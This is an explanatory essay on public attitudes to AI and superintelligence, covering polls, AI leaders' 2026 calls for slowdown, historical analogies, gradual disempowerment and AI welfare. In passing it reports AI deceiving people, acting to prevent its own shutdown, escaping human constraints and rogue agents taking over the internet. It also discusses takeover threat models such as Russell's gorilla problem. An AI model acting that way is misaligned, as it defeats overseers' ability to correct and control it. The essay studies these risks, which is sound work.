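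Wording may also be why pollsters disagree about which generation worries most. Fortune reports that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Similarly, in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, 57% of people aged 18 to 25 considered AI very or extremely risky for society, compared with 44% of those 65 and older (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). But the AI Policy Institute found that concern outweighed excitement for 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those 65 and older. The institute asked people to weigh the two feelings against each other, so someone who thinks AI is very risky but is more excited than concerned would count as worried in the Wisconsin survey but not in the institute's.

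Together, these polls seem to show that a large majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under binding rules. Whether most of them want to prohibit superhuman AI depends on which other options a poll offers.

### China, India and other countries

Americans were among the people most worried about AI in a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025. Half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. In India, 89% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 44% in the United States.

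In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online samples in countries such as China and India are more urban, educated and connected than the general population. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes.

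These problems could exaggerate the gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain fully. A farmer in Bihar who asks a chatbot about a sick child may compare it with a clinic half a day away, while someone in Boston may compare it with her own pediatrician. People in countries that have grown quickly have also seen new technology and higher incomes arrive together. AI may look more like a complement where skilled help is scarce and more like a competitor where many people sell that help for a living.

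Neither Pew nor Ipsos asked about AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, so enthusiasm for today's products in India and China is weak evidence of how people there would react to superintelligence. YouGov did ask about smarter-than-human AI in a January 2025 poll of 2,344 adults in Britain, and 60% supported banning its development. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants such a law, commissioned the poll.

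### Worry, use and votes

Americans have become gloomier about AI while using it more. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026 found that 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about, up from 37% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup reports the same pattern among young adults.

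People can use chatbots and still mean it when they tell pollsters they fear superintelligence. A nurse who gives up her chatbot will have a slower evening but won't delay superintelligence, and she fears a different product from the one she uses.

A more direct question in the March poll asked people to suppose that AI had been proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. People seem willing to use a superhuman system as long as a human stays involved, although "both" may also have seemed the safest answer to give a pollster.

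Voting is a harder test of how much people care, since a voter has to give up something else she wants. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 about 1% or fewer named technology of any kind. AI was surely more prominent by the November 2026 midterms. The AI Policy Institute had found in June that 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, and Mousicos suggested that fear of AI could influence the results. But voting on an issue is difficult when neither party has a clear position on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

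### AI experts and the public

AI experts, one kind of elite, are far more hopeful about AI than the public. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts in the second half of 2024. The experts were authors and speakers at AI conferences.

| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
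| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will mean fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |

The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, or because AI makes their own skills more valuable. The third row supports the second explanation, since experts were three times as likely as ordinary adults to expect to gain personally. The two groups had similar views on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of experts worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would go too far.

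Researchers were also divided about how fast AI should progress. In a late 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers what rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one and 38% a faster one. Both surveys predate the systems that alarmed many experts in 2026, so the gap between researchers and the public may well have narrowed.

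### The company leaders who asked for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, the heads of the leading AI laboratories appeared to join the majority who want AI to slow down. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours.

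Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has been advancing so fast since about the summer that work on preventing its risks needs time to catch up. One danger he described is that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his three-part proposal. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments would help the companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and perhaps ending with a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

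The slowdown Amodei wants is modest. He wants progress to go from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and promises that "Progress will still seem fast". He also thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese rivals. A voter who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may be picturing something much closer to a halt.

Amodei had a good deal to gain from limits on the rate of progress, which might help Anthropic stay ahead of its competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about potential revenue of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, and even that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but does not think the leader of the race should set its pace. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared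 the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to write rules that suit themselves.

The others had their own interests. Legislators were already asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems, so any AI company might prefer milder rules that it had helped design. Musk's company was behind the leaders and could use a pause to catch up. Google, which employs Hassabis, earns most of its money outside AI, so a slowdown would cost it less than it would cost a company that sells little besides AI.

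These motives are a reason to check what the leaders did afterward. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, which meant giving up or at least postponing a great deal of money. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. But Anthropic released a stronger model on November 9 and went public ten days later, and the Associated Press put its value after the first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation and lists further voluntary steps.

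A company can ask for joint limits and keep competing without being hypocritical, because if it slows down alone, it may lose its place to a less careful rival. Two governments that distrust each other have the same problem. Sacks ignores this problem in his dare. However, any company that would rather not slow down can always use the problem as an excuse.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI that automates its own development. Many of them own shares whose value depends on rapid progress, so the letter went somewhat against their financial interests.

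The public had little trust in the leaders of AI companies, who seemed to be its allies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in them and 45% had none.

### Trump and the Chinese Communist Party

President Trump first blamed the alarm on "very negative forces", and on September 14 called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced a government task force on superintelligence. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

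He has said he opposes a slowdown because China would take the lead. He also has allies in the technology industry, and AI investment has supported the economic growth that presidents like to take credit for. But 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in September, just before the midterms, and 91% told Quinnipiac that guardrails were at least somewhat important. The change in tone brought him closer to voters but committed him to very little, because almost any rule can count as a guardrail and he can call any rule he dislikes robust regulation.

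In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. It weakens Berkowitz's claim, made in September, that nobody in China was having the same kind of "we'd-better-stop moment". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

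The party has its own reasons to take this seriously. It depends on control, and an AI system that escaped human constraints would also escape the party's. China also has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so an international limit would hold it back less, and talk of shared danger may help its diplomacy. These motives don't make the warning insincere, but a single essay doesn't establish policy, and China has continued to promote AI throughout its economy.

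### Religious leaders and the superintelligence statement

Most church leaders have objected less to machines that outperform people than to the idea that people's value depends on their performance. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from skills or intellectual achievements. On this view, a machine can outperform people at everything measurable without threatening human dignity, although the people who own the machine can still threaten it. Soon after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV said he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour".

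That month, the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump, whom both had supported. They wanted the United States to develop powerful AI tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. They risked losing some influence with a president who wanted no limits on AI. If people's work loses value, more of them may turn to religious leaders for meaning, though some may take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a priest.

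In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including many kinds of elites: the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Three days before the statement, the institute had published its poll, in which 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built.

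Most signers gave up nothing by signing, because they were not building superintelligence. Some stood to benefit. Bengio runs a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI and needs donors who take the danger seriously, and Bannon's politics gain from a fight with technology billionaires. Hinton had more to lose, since he had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and was now warning about the results of his life's work. These people share no obvious interest, so self-interest is less likely to explain the statement as a whole.

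### Whether educated elites resist most

According to one popular theory, highly educated people resist AI most because their status depends on being clever, and AI could make cleverness less valuable. A professor would then find it harder than a carpenter to admire a machine that writes better essays than professors do.

This theory has some support. It fits Tesser's model and specialists' frequent dislike of algorithms in their own field. Ekaterina Jussupow and her colleagues found in 2022 that doctors and medical students who felt AI threatened their professional identity were more resistant to using it. The Future of Life Institute's survey seems to support the theory too. It scored people on how much they knew about what AI can do, and the highest scorers were more likely to have been to college. Of the highest scorers, 79% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop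 superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

But the quiz gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had read about these dangers would score higher and worry more, regardless of what their status depended on.

Comparing people directly by education gives a different result. The table uses Quinnipiac's March 2026 survey and the October 2025 Wisconsin survey. The less educated group has no four-year degree in the Quinnipiac survey and no education beyond high school in the Wisconsin survey.

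| View of AI | Less educated | Four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited (Quinnipiac) | 31% | 43% |
| Very concerned (Quinnipiac) | 38% | 39% |
| Very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac) | 77% | 86% |
| Very or extremely risky for society (Wisconsin) | 48% | 48% |
| Support industry funding of AI research (Wisconsin) | 39% | 61% |

Graduates were more likely to be at least somewhat concerned, which is the only row that supports the theory. They were also more excited and much more willing to see companies fund AI research. The Future of Life Institute surveyed adults and found that 41% of those who were happy for superhuman AI to go ahead under current conditions had been to college, a slightly higher share than in the population, and 22% worked in technology. The richest people were the least resistant. Quinnipiac found that 52% of people in households earning over $200,000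 were excited about AI, compared with 29% in those earning less than $50,000.

These figures count against the claim that educated people in general resist most. They do not quite refute the idea about status, because most graduates are not professors, and a sales manager with a degree may take more pride in contacts than in intellect. No poll here separates people whose status depends on intellectual work from other graduates. Even within intellectual professions, the most admired people do not always resist most. Tenured mathematicians often welcomed AI proofs more readily than postdocs, who had less status to defend.

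Educated opponents of AI may just get more public attention. A novelist who resents a chatbot can publish an essay about it, while a truck driver's opinion usually reaches the newspapers only if a reporter calls him. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press he could picture self-driving trucks on Interstate 35 day and night. His main worry was losing his job. Blue-collar and white-collar workers in Quinnipiac's March poll were about equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, at 73% and 71%.

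A better test would compare people with similar incomes and job security who differ in how much of their pride rests on their intellect. Researchers would show each person a machine that beats them at the work they care about. If professors object no more than carpenters do to a robot that builds better cabinets, the theory is wrong, and the professors' objection reflects an ordinary dislike of being outdone rather than something peculiar to intellectuals.

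## What historical cases can and cannot predict about AI

Nobody has yet compared professors with carpenters in this way, so people who want to predict reactions to AI often turn to history. The claim that people will get used to AI because they got used to the power loom is an argument from analogy, and philosophers know a good deal about how such arguments fail.

### How an argument from the past works

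In an argument by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are alike in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other plausibly has that feature too. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and it did.

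The philosopher Thomas Reid used the same form of argument in 1785 to suggest that other planets might have life. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and spin on an axis, and several have moons. Reid listed more similarities than Schaumann had, but his argument was much weaker, because he could not say what spinning or having a moon had to do with life.

Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, argues that a good analogy has to state a clear relationship that can extend to new cases. This gives two conditions. In the familiar case, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature one wants to predict, for example by causing it. The new case must not differ in a way that would break that connection.

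An argument from the history of being outperformed therefore needs three premises:

1. In a past case, the newcomer or machine had a certain feature.
2. That feature caused the reaction.
3. AI has the feature too, and nothing else about AI prevents it from having the same effect.

The first premise, about what happened in the past, is often false because people misremember it. Many Luddites worked on knitting machines all day, which undermines the forecast that workers will hate AI as the Luddites supposedly hated machines. Similarly, polls in 1957 mostly showed no panic over Sputnik outside Washington, so Sputnik is a weak basis for predicting public panic over Chinese AI.

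The second premise, that one event caused the other, is false if the two merely happened together. China published its national AI plan 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but officials had been working toward such a plan for other reasons. Causes are hard to establish even with good records. Caprettini and Voth, for example, needed soil maps to separate the effect of threshing machines on riots from the other causes of unrest in a parish.

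A historical case can closely resemble AI and still predict it poorly if the two differ in a way that affects the outcome. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles those lakes more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but ancient Mars was the better candidate because cold makes life harder. Professional Go survived partly by keeping programs out of tournaments, but if a hospital kept out a program that reads X-rays, its patients would get worse care.

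Many comparisons between AI and earlier technologies lack a testable premise. In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) argue that people who call AI the new printing press or the new electricity rarely say which property they mean. They also distinguish structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on what people do with it. The production of thousands of identical texts was a structural consequence of the printing press. The split in the Catholic Church was a contingent one, because it also required people to translate the Bible and princes to protect the reformers.

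### How leaders have misused the past

Bad analogies have had serious consequences. While President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send large forces to Vietnam, he wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." He meant the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Khong (2021) recounts in *Beware of Munich* that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich.

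*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of the Vietnam decisions, uses interviews and declassified documents to argue that historical analogies influence which policies leaders choose, as well as helping to justify them afterward. Leaders use analogies to work out what kind of situation they are in. They often pick the wrong ones because they go by "superficial similarities" (Khong, quoted in Hornstein, 2021, *Afghanistanization*).

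People also use historical cases to justify their positions. *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* (Brands and Suri, 2016) describes the American debate over Afghanistan in 2009, when each side had its own book about Vietnam. White House skeptics read one about the folly of gradual escalation, while the Pentagon preferred one whose thesis was that the army had learned how to win but lost support at home. Both books were about the same war, so choosing Vietnam as the comparison didn't settle the debate. Similarly, an executive can cite the Luddites to argue that resistance is useless, and a union organizer can cite them to argue that workers had good reasons to resist.

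Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course on the uses of history to officials at Harvard, suggested a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. As *Book Review of Thinking Time* (Garzon, 2023) summarizes it, officials should, before acting, write down what is known, what is unclear and what they are only presuming. They should then list how the past case is like the present one and how it differs.

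One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. After doctors found a virus at an army base that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, President Ford announced a program to vaccinate the whole country. According to History News Network's *Lessons From a Plague That Wasn't*, the virus never became a killer. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time the program stopped. The resemblance was real, but Ford's advisers did not know whether the new virus could spread as the old one had. During the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, President Kennedy's advisers raised comparisons with Pearl Harbor and the Suez crisis but dropped them after examining them.

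### How AI differs from earlier newcomers and machines

A list of differences is useful only if each one changes a prediction. Six seem important enough to do so.

A company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers allow. AT&T replaced its operators city by city, but a model that can do a job in one city can do it in every city. If employers adopt it quickly, many people may lose the same work in the same months, as the threshers did, which would make organized anger more likely than it was among the operators. Copying also makes sabotage less effective, because destroying one computer does not destroy the model. Opponents are more likely to target data centers, which nobody can copy. Copying makes agreements between states harder to check, too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that the usual methods of arms control work poorly on software, so some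 researchers suggest controlling chips instead.

Earlier rivals also stopped gaining ground. American alarm about Japan faded when Japan's growth slowed, but nobody knows when AI will stop improving. Agreements about AI will therefore tend to go out of date. Hollywood's writers have a contract until 2030, and by then studios may have models far better than any the negotiators had seen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that people and companies may stop investing in a skill before AI acquires it, because they expect that it will. Reactions could then come years before the job losses, as they did among the young mathematicians at MIT and elsewhere.

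AI can do work in many fields, so the people it displaces have fewer other jobs to move to than farm laborers near factory towns had. Someone who leaves translation for bookkeeping may find that AI already does that work too. If people who cannot move to other work are more likely to protest, AI should cause more protest than a machine with one use. However, translators and bookkeepers do not live in the same villages or belong to the same union, so they may find it harder to organize than the croppers of Yorkshire did.

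Companies own AI, whereas an immigrant student owned his abilities and could profit from them. In this respect, power looms are a better guide than university admissions. Their history suggests that people will direct much of their anger at AI's owners, and that sharing the money from AI more fairly would satisfy some of the people who are angry. Company ownership is also contingent, in Qadri's sense, so governments could change it. But blaming the owner has limits. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems also influence events in ways that are not fully predictable or attributable to any one person, and that policies that treat AI purely as a tool fail to account for this.

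Jewish Americans could vote, sue and organize, and laws against discrimination helped end the limits on their admission to universities. AI systems can do none of this for themselves, so there is less reason to expect human-only contests and jobs to disappear in the same way. The owners and users of AI systems can still lobby for access, but they will be defending their own interests. A company that sells AI to law firms will fight a ban on AI legal advice, but it has no reason to care whether a program is allowed to win the chess championship.

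Finally, users come to depend on AI, and some become fond of it, as nobody is known to have done with the shearing frame. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists attachment and reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, among the forces that could change how AI spreads. Dependence should make a ban harder to pass each year, but it doesn't guarantee goodwill. Many medieval towns attacked the Jewish lenders they depended on.

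### When a tool becomes a rival

Newcomers were generally safer when their work complemented that of the local population than when it competed with it. A group could change from one role to the other, as Jewish lenders did in Protestant towns, but this usually took decades. An AI system could make that change faster, making an illustrator more productive this year and replacing her the year after next.

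Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool earns her an extra 10 a year for two years, because she can take more commissions. From the third year, her clients use the tool themselves and she loses 15 a year. If a gain next year is worth a fraction *d* of the same gain today, the tool is worth this much to her:

10 + 10*d* − 15(*d*² + *d*³ + …) = 10(1 + *d*) − 15*d*²/(1 − *d*)

With *d* at 0.9, the total is −102.5, so if she could keep the tool out of her trade altogether, she should do it in the first good year. If *d* is below about 0.63, the total is positive and she will welcome the tool. Impatience makes people more likely to accept a dangerous newcomer here, whereas in the toy calculation about trading minorities it made them more likely to attack a useful one.

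Even a patient illustrator may not foresee being replaced. If the tool helped her forever, it would be worth 100. She would accept it if she thought the chance of being replaced was below about 49%. Her experience is also misleading, because every month of the first two years gives her more evidence that the tool is good for her.

Kulveit and colleagues show a similar pattern for the whole economy, in a simplified model based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. As machines take over more tasks, wages at first rise, then collapse before the last task is automated. A likely reason is that the tasks only people can do are a bottleneck for everything else, so they become more valuable until there are too few of them for all the people who need work. If the model is roughly right, workers could learn very little from rising wages about whether AI will replace them.

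The illustrator also loses bargaining power over time. Her clients still need her in the first year but no longer do by the third, so she would do best to ask for protection while she is still content. Few people organize when things are going well. Hollywood's writers were a partial exception in 2023, when they organized while the threat from AI was still mostly in the future. The clearest prediction is that approval of AI at work may stay high until shortly before it collapses, and that people who change their minds may by then have little bargaining power.

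### Whether caution about AI can be prejudice

When Harvard limited the number of Jewish students it admitted, it wronged applicants who had the same claim to fair treatment as everybody else. A chess program barred from a tournament has no such claim, because as far as anyone knows it has lost nothing it cares about. This difference remains even if the incumbents in both cases changed the rules because they were losing.

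Calling caution about AI "prejudice" therefore needs an argument. Sometimes the word only means a belief that goes beyond the evidence. A reader who enjoys a story but rates it lower after learning that AI wrote it may be prejudiced in this sense without wronging anyone. Excluding AI can also wrong people, such as patients who get a worse diagnosis. And caution about AI can disguise ordinary prejudice. In one experiment, reviewers penalized women and older programmers more than others for using AI. To claim that caution wrongs the AI itself, someone would have to show that the AI has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it.

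In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. They held that an AI system could in principle have the same feelings and hopes as a person, and that being made of silicon would not justify treating it worse. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or otherwise have interests, and that companies should prepare for it. People who agree can add that incumbents have often denied the interests of those who were useful to them.

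This is a serious argument, but superhuman ability does little to support it. Stockfish plays chess better than any human, and hardly anyone thinks it can suffer. Models' statements on the subject are also weak evidence, because models learned to talk about feelings from human writing. They can be unreliable even about other people's opinions. *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) asked leading models whether Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, think that models deserve moral consideration. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered that the two critics see no obligation to give models such consideration, while Claude Fable 5.2 answered that they take the question seriously.

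Having interests is also different from having an equal claim to a job, a prize or a vote. A dog has an interest in not being hurt but no claim to a university place. If every copy of a model had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could win every election. So a person can believe that some AI systems deserve kindness and still want strict limits on what they may do. She may want the limits partly for the AI's sake, because developers who go slowly are less likely to create a mind and mistreat it by accident.

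### What the record leaves out

Historical records make conflict over new machines look more common than it was, because riots produce trials, troop movements and newspaper reports, while a bookkeeper's purchase of a calculator usually goes unrecorded. Suppose workers fought ten of 100 new machines, and historians wrote about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. A reader would find resistance in eight of 17 cases, or 47%, when the true figure is 10%.

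The best way to avoid selecting only violent cases is to also count the places where no violence occurred, as the studies of Indian ports, threshing machines and pogroms did. Their results are more useful for prediction than a dramatic story about a single mill. But each of these studies still covers a subject with a history of violence. Nobody has drawn a random sample of all the occasions on which a person or machine outperformed the incumbents, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

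Because of the same problem, someone who studies only the technologies around her will conclude that resistance fails. People remember the defeat of opponents such as the Luddites as a lesson about progress. If opponents win early enough, however, the technology never spreads, and later generations may assume that it was no good.

Hindsight also makes the past seem more predictable than it was. A framework knitter in 1812 didn't know that factory work would eventually make his descendants richer, and this was little comfort to him, since British wages rose slowly until about the 1840s. People in 2026 likewise don't know how AI will turn out. Historical cases also come only from events that people survived, so they provide little evidence about mistakes that would leave no survivors.

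### Whether resistance always fades

The most common lesson from history is that people object to every new technology and then get used to it. Some cases support this. Chess players study with the programs that beat them, and people no longer campaign against knitting machines.

Resistance can end for very different reasons. Chess players found that engines did not take away their audience, while the Luddites faced soldiers and hanging. A forecast that opposition to AI will fade therefore can't show whether people will be content or just defeated, or whether the opponents were wrong.

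Resistance to something new does not always fade. Most European countries grow no genetically modified crops, about 30 years after the first ones went on sale elsewhere. Many countries still ban human cloning, although scientists have been able to clone mammals since 1996. Hostility to newcomers can also get much worse before it ends, as it did in Hungary between 1920 and 1944.

The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. If resistance to earlier machines faded because displaced workers, or at least their children, found other jobs, resistance to AI should fade only if there are other jobs to find. If it faded because the machines became familiar, resistance to AI may well fade too, although people have less time to get used to a system that changes every few months.

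### Gorillas and humans

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made a much darker comparison in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now survive only where humans allow them to. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep control of their own future once machines are much more intelligent than they are.

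Stuart Russell compares humans living with superhuman AI to gorillas living with humans. Immigrants, rival states and power looms never exceeded the incumbents at everything, so those cases don't show what happens to a group that falls behind in general intelligence. Gorillas did fall behind, and most of the harm that followed was an unintended result of people taking land, timber and minerals from their habitat. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, which supports Russell's point that the gorillas' fate depends on human decisions.

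AI's relationship to humans also differs greatly from humans' relationship to gorillas. Gorillas did not design or test humans and had no way to switch them off, whereas AI developers can at least try to do all three. Humans evolved to survive and reproduce, while an AI system's aims depend on its training. People disagree about whether training reliably produces the aims developers intend, and the comparison with gorillas cannot settle that question.

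Philosophers distinguish an analogy that makes a conclusion *probable* from one that only shows it is worth investigating. Russell's comparison of people to gorillas is a good analogy of the second kind. It is a counterexample to the claim that a less intelligent species is safe as long as the more intelligent one means no harm. It provides little evidence about how likely people are to end up like gorillas, and none about how people will react along the way, because the gorillas did not know what was happening.

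### The argument that acceptance is the danger

Kulveit and colleagues agree that people may lose control to AI, but they think this could happen because people accept AI one reasonable decision at a time, without a hostile AI or even a sudden advance. They call this gradual disempowerment.

They begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They partly credit voting and shopping, but give more weight to the fact that these systems cannot run without people. Consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep his guards reasonably happy.

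If AI can do the work people do better and at lower cost, companies and states no longer need people to do it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that insists on human officers fears losing a war, so each has a good reason to hand a little more control to AI. Companies can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades, so politics may not correct the effects of this competition. In the milder outcome, people are rich but no longer decide anything important. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use these more profitably.

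According to this argument, new technology has usually made people better off because economies still needed them, but AI may remove that need. In Bartha's terms, this is a difference that breaks the connection between new technology and people being better off. The illustrator's case also supports the argument, because it shows how people can welcome each step toward a result they would reject.

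The main historical evidence offered for the argument that AI could weaken citizens' influence over the state is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and so has less reason to listen to its citizens. Norway is a counterexample. It grew rich on oil and remained one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. However, Norway still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, and the argument is about a state that would not need them for such work.

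Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the forces that speed the process up but leave out those that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict and people changing their minds. These accounts describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be very unusual. He thinks the greatest disruption might come from the expectation of superhuman AI, before any such system exists.

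Events in 2026 give him some support. Residents blocked data centers, mathematicians organized, and the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown while people were still firmly in charge. But Kulveit and colleagues also expected some opposition. They claim that competition will defeat it, and Anthropic did release a stronger model two months after its chief executive asked for slower progress.

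Their argument can be checked over time. They propose tracking how much of the economy goes to AI, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create. If workers still receive around 60% of national income after AI has spread through most offices, the economic part of the argument will look much weaker.

### Whether institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. Two of them developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. American factories, for example, took about 40 years after the first power stations to run mostly on electric motors, largely because owners had to rearrange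 the buildings and the work.

Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. Kapoor and colleagues agree with skeptics that clinical trials would still take years, however fast AI discovers drugs, but they want to know whether trials could safely be made faster. They criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also doubt that AI research will soon be fully automated, because they see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

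The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that institutions don't always control how AI is adopted. A hospital must wait for a regulator's approval, but a student can start using a chatbot immediately, while a factory owner in 1900 could not electrify his building that easily. Competition can also weaken institutions' control. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a bank that keeps a person in every decision to lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law holds both to the same rule.

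Mathematics is a good test because AI advanced so quickly there. Institutions slowed some consequences, such as changes to prizes and hiring, but most of the young mathematicians who answered the MIT survey had lost motivation before their departments changed any rules. This suggests that while institutions may well set the pace at which AI changes jobs and laws, they have much less control over when people begin to feel that a machine has overtaken them.
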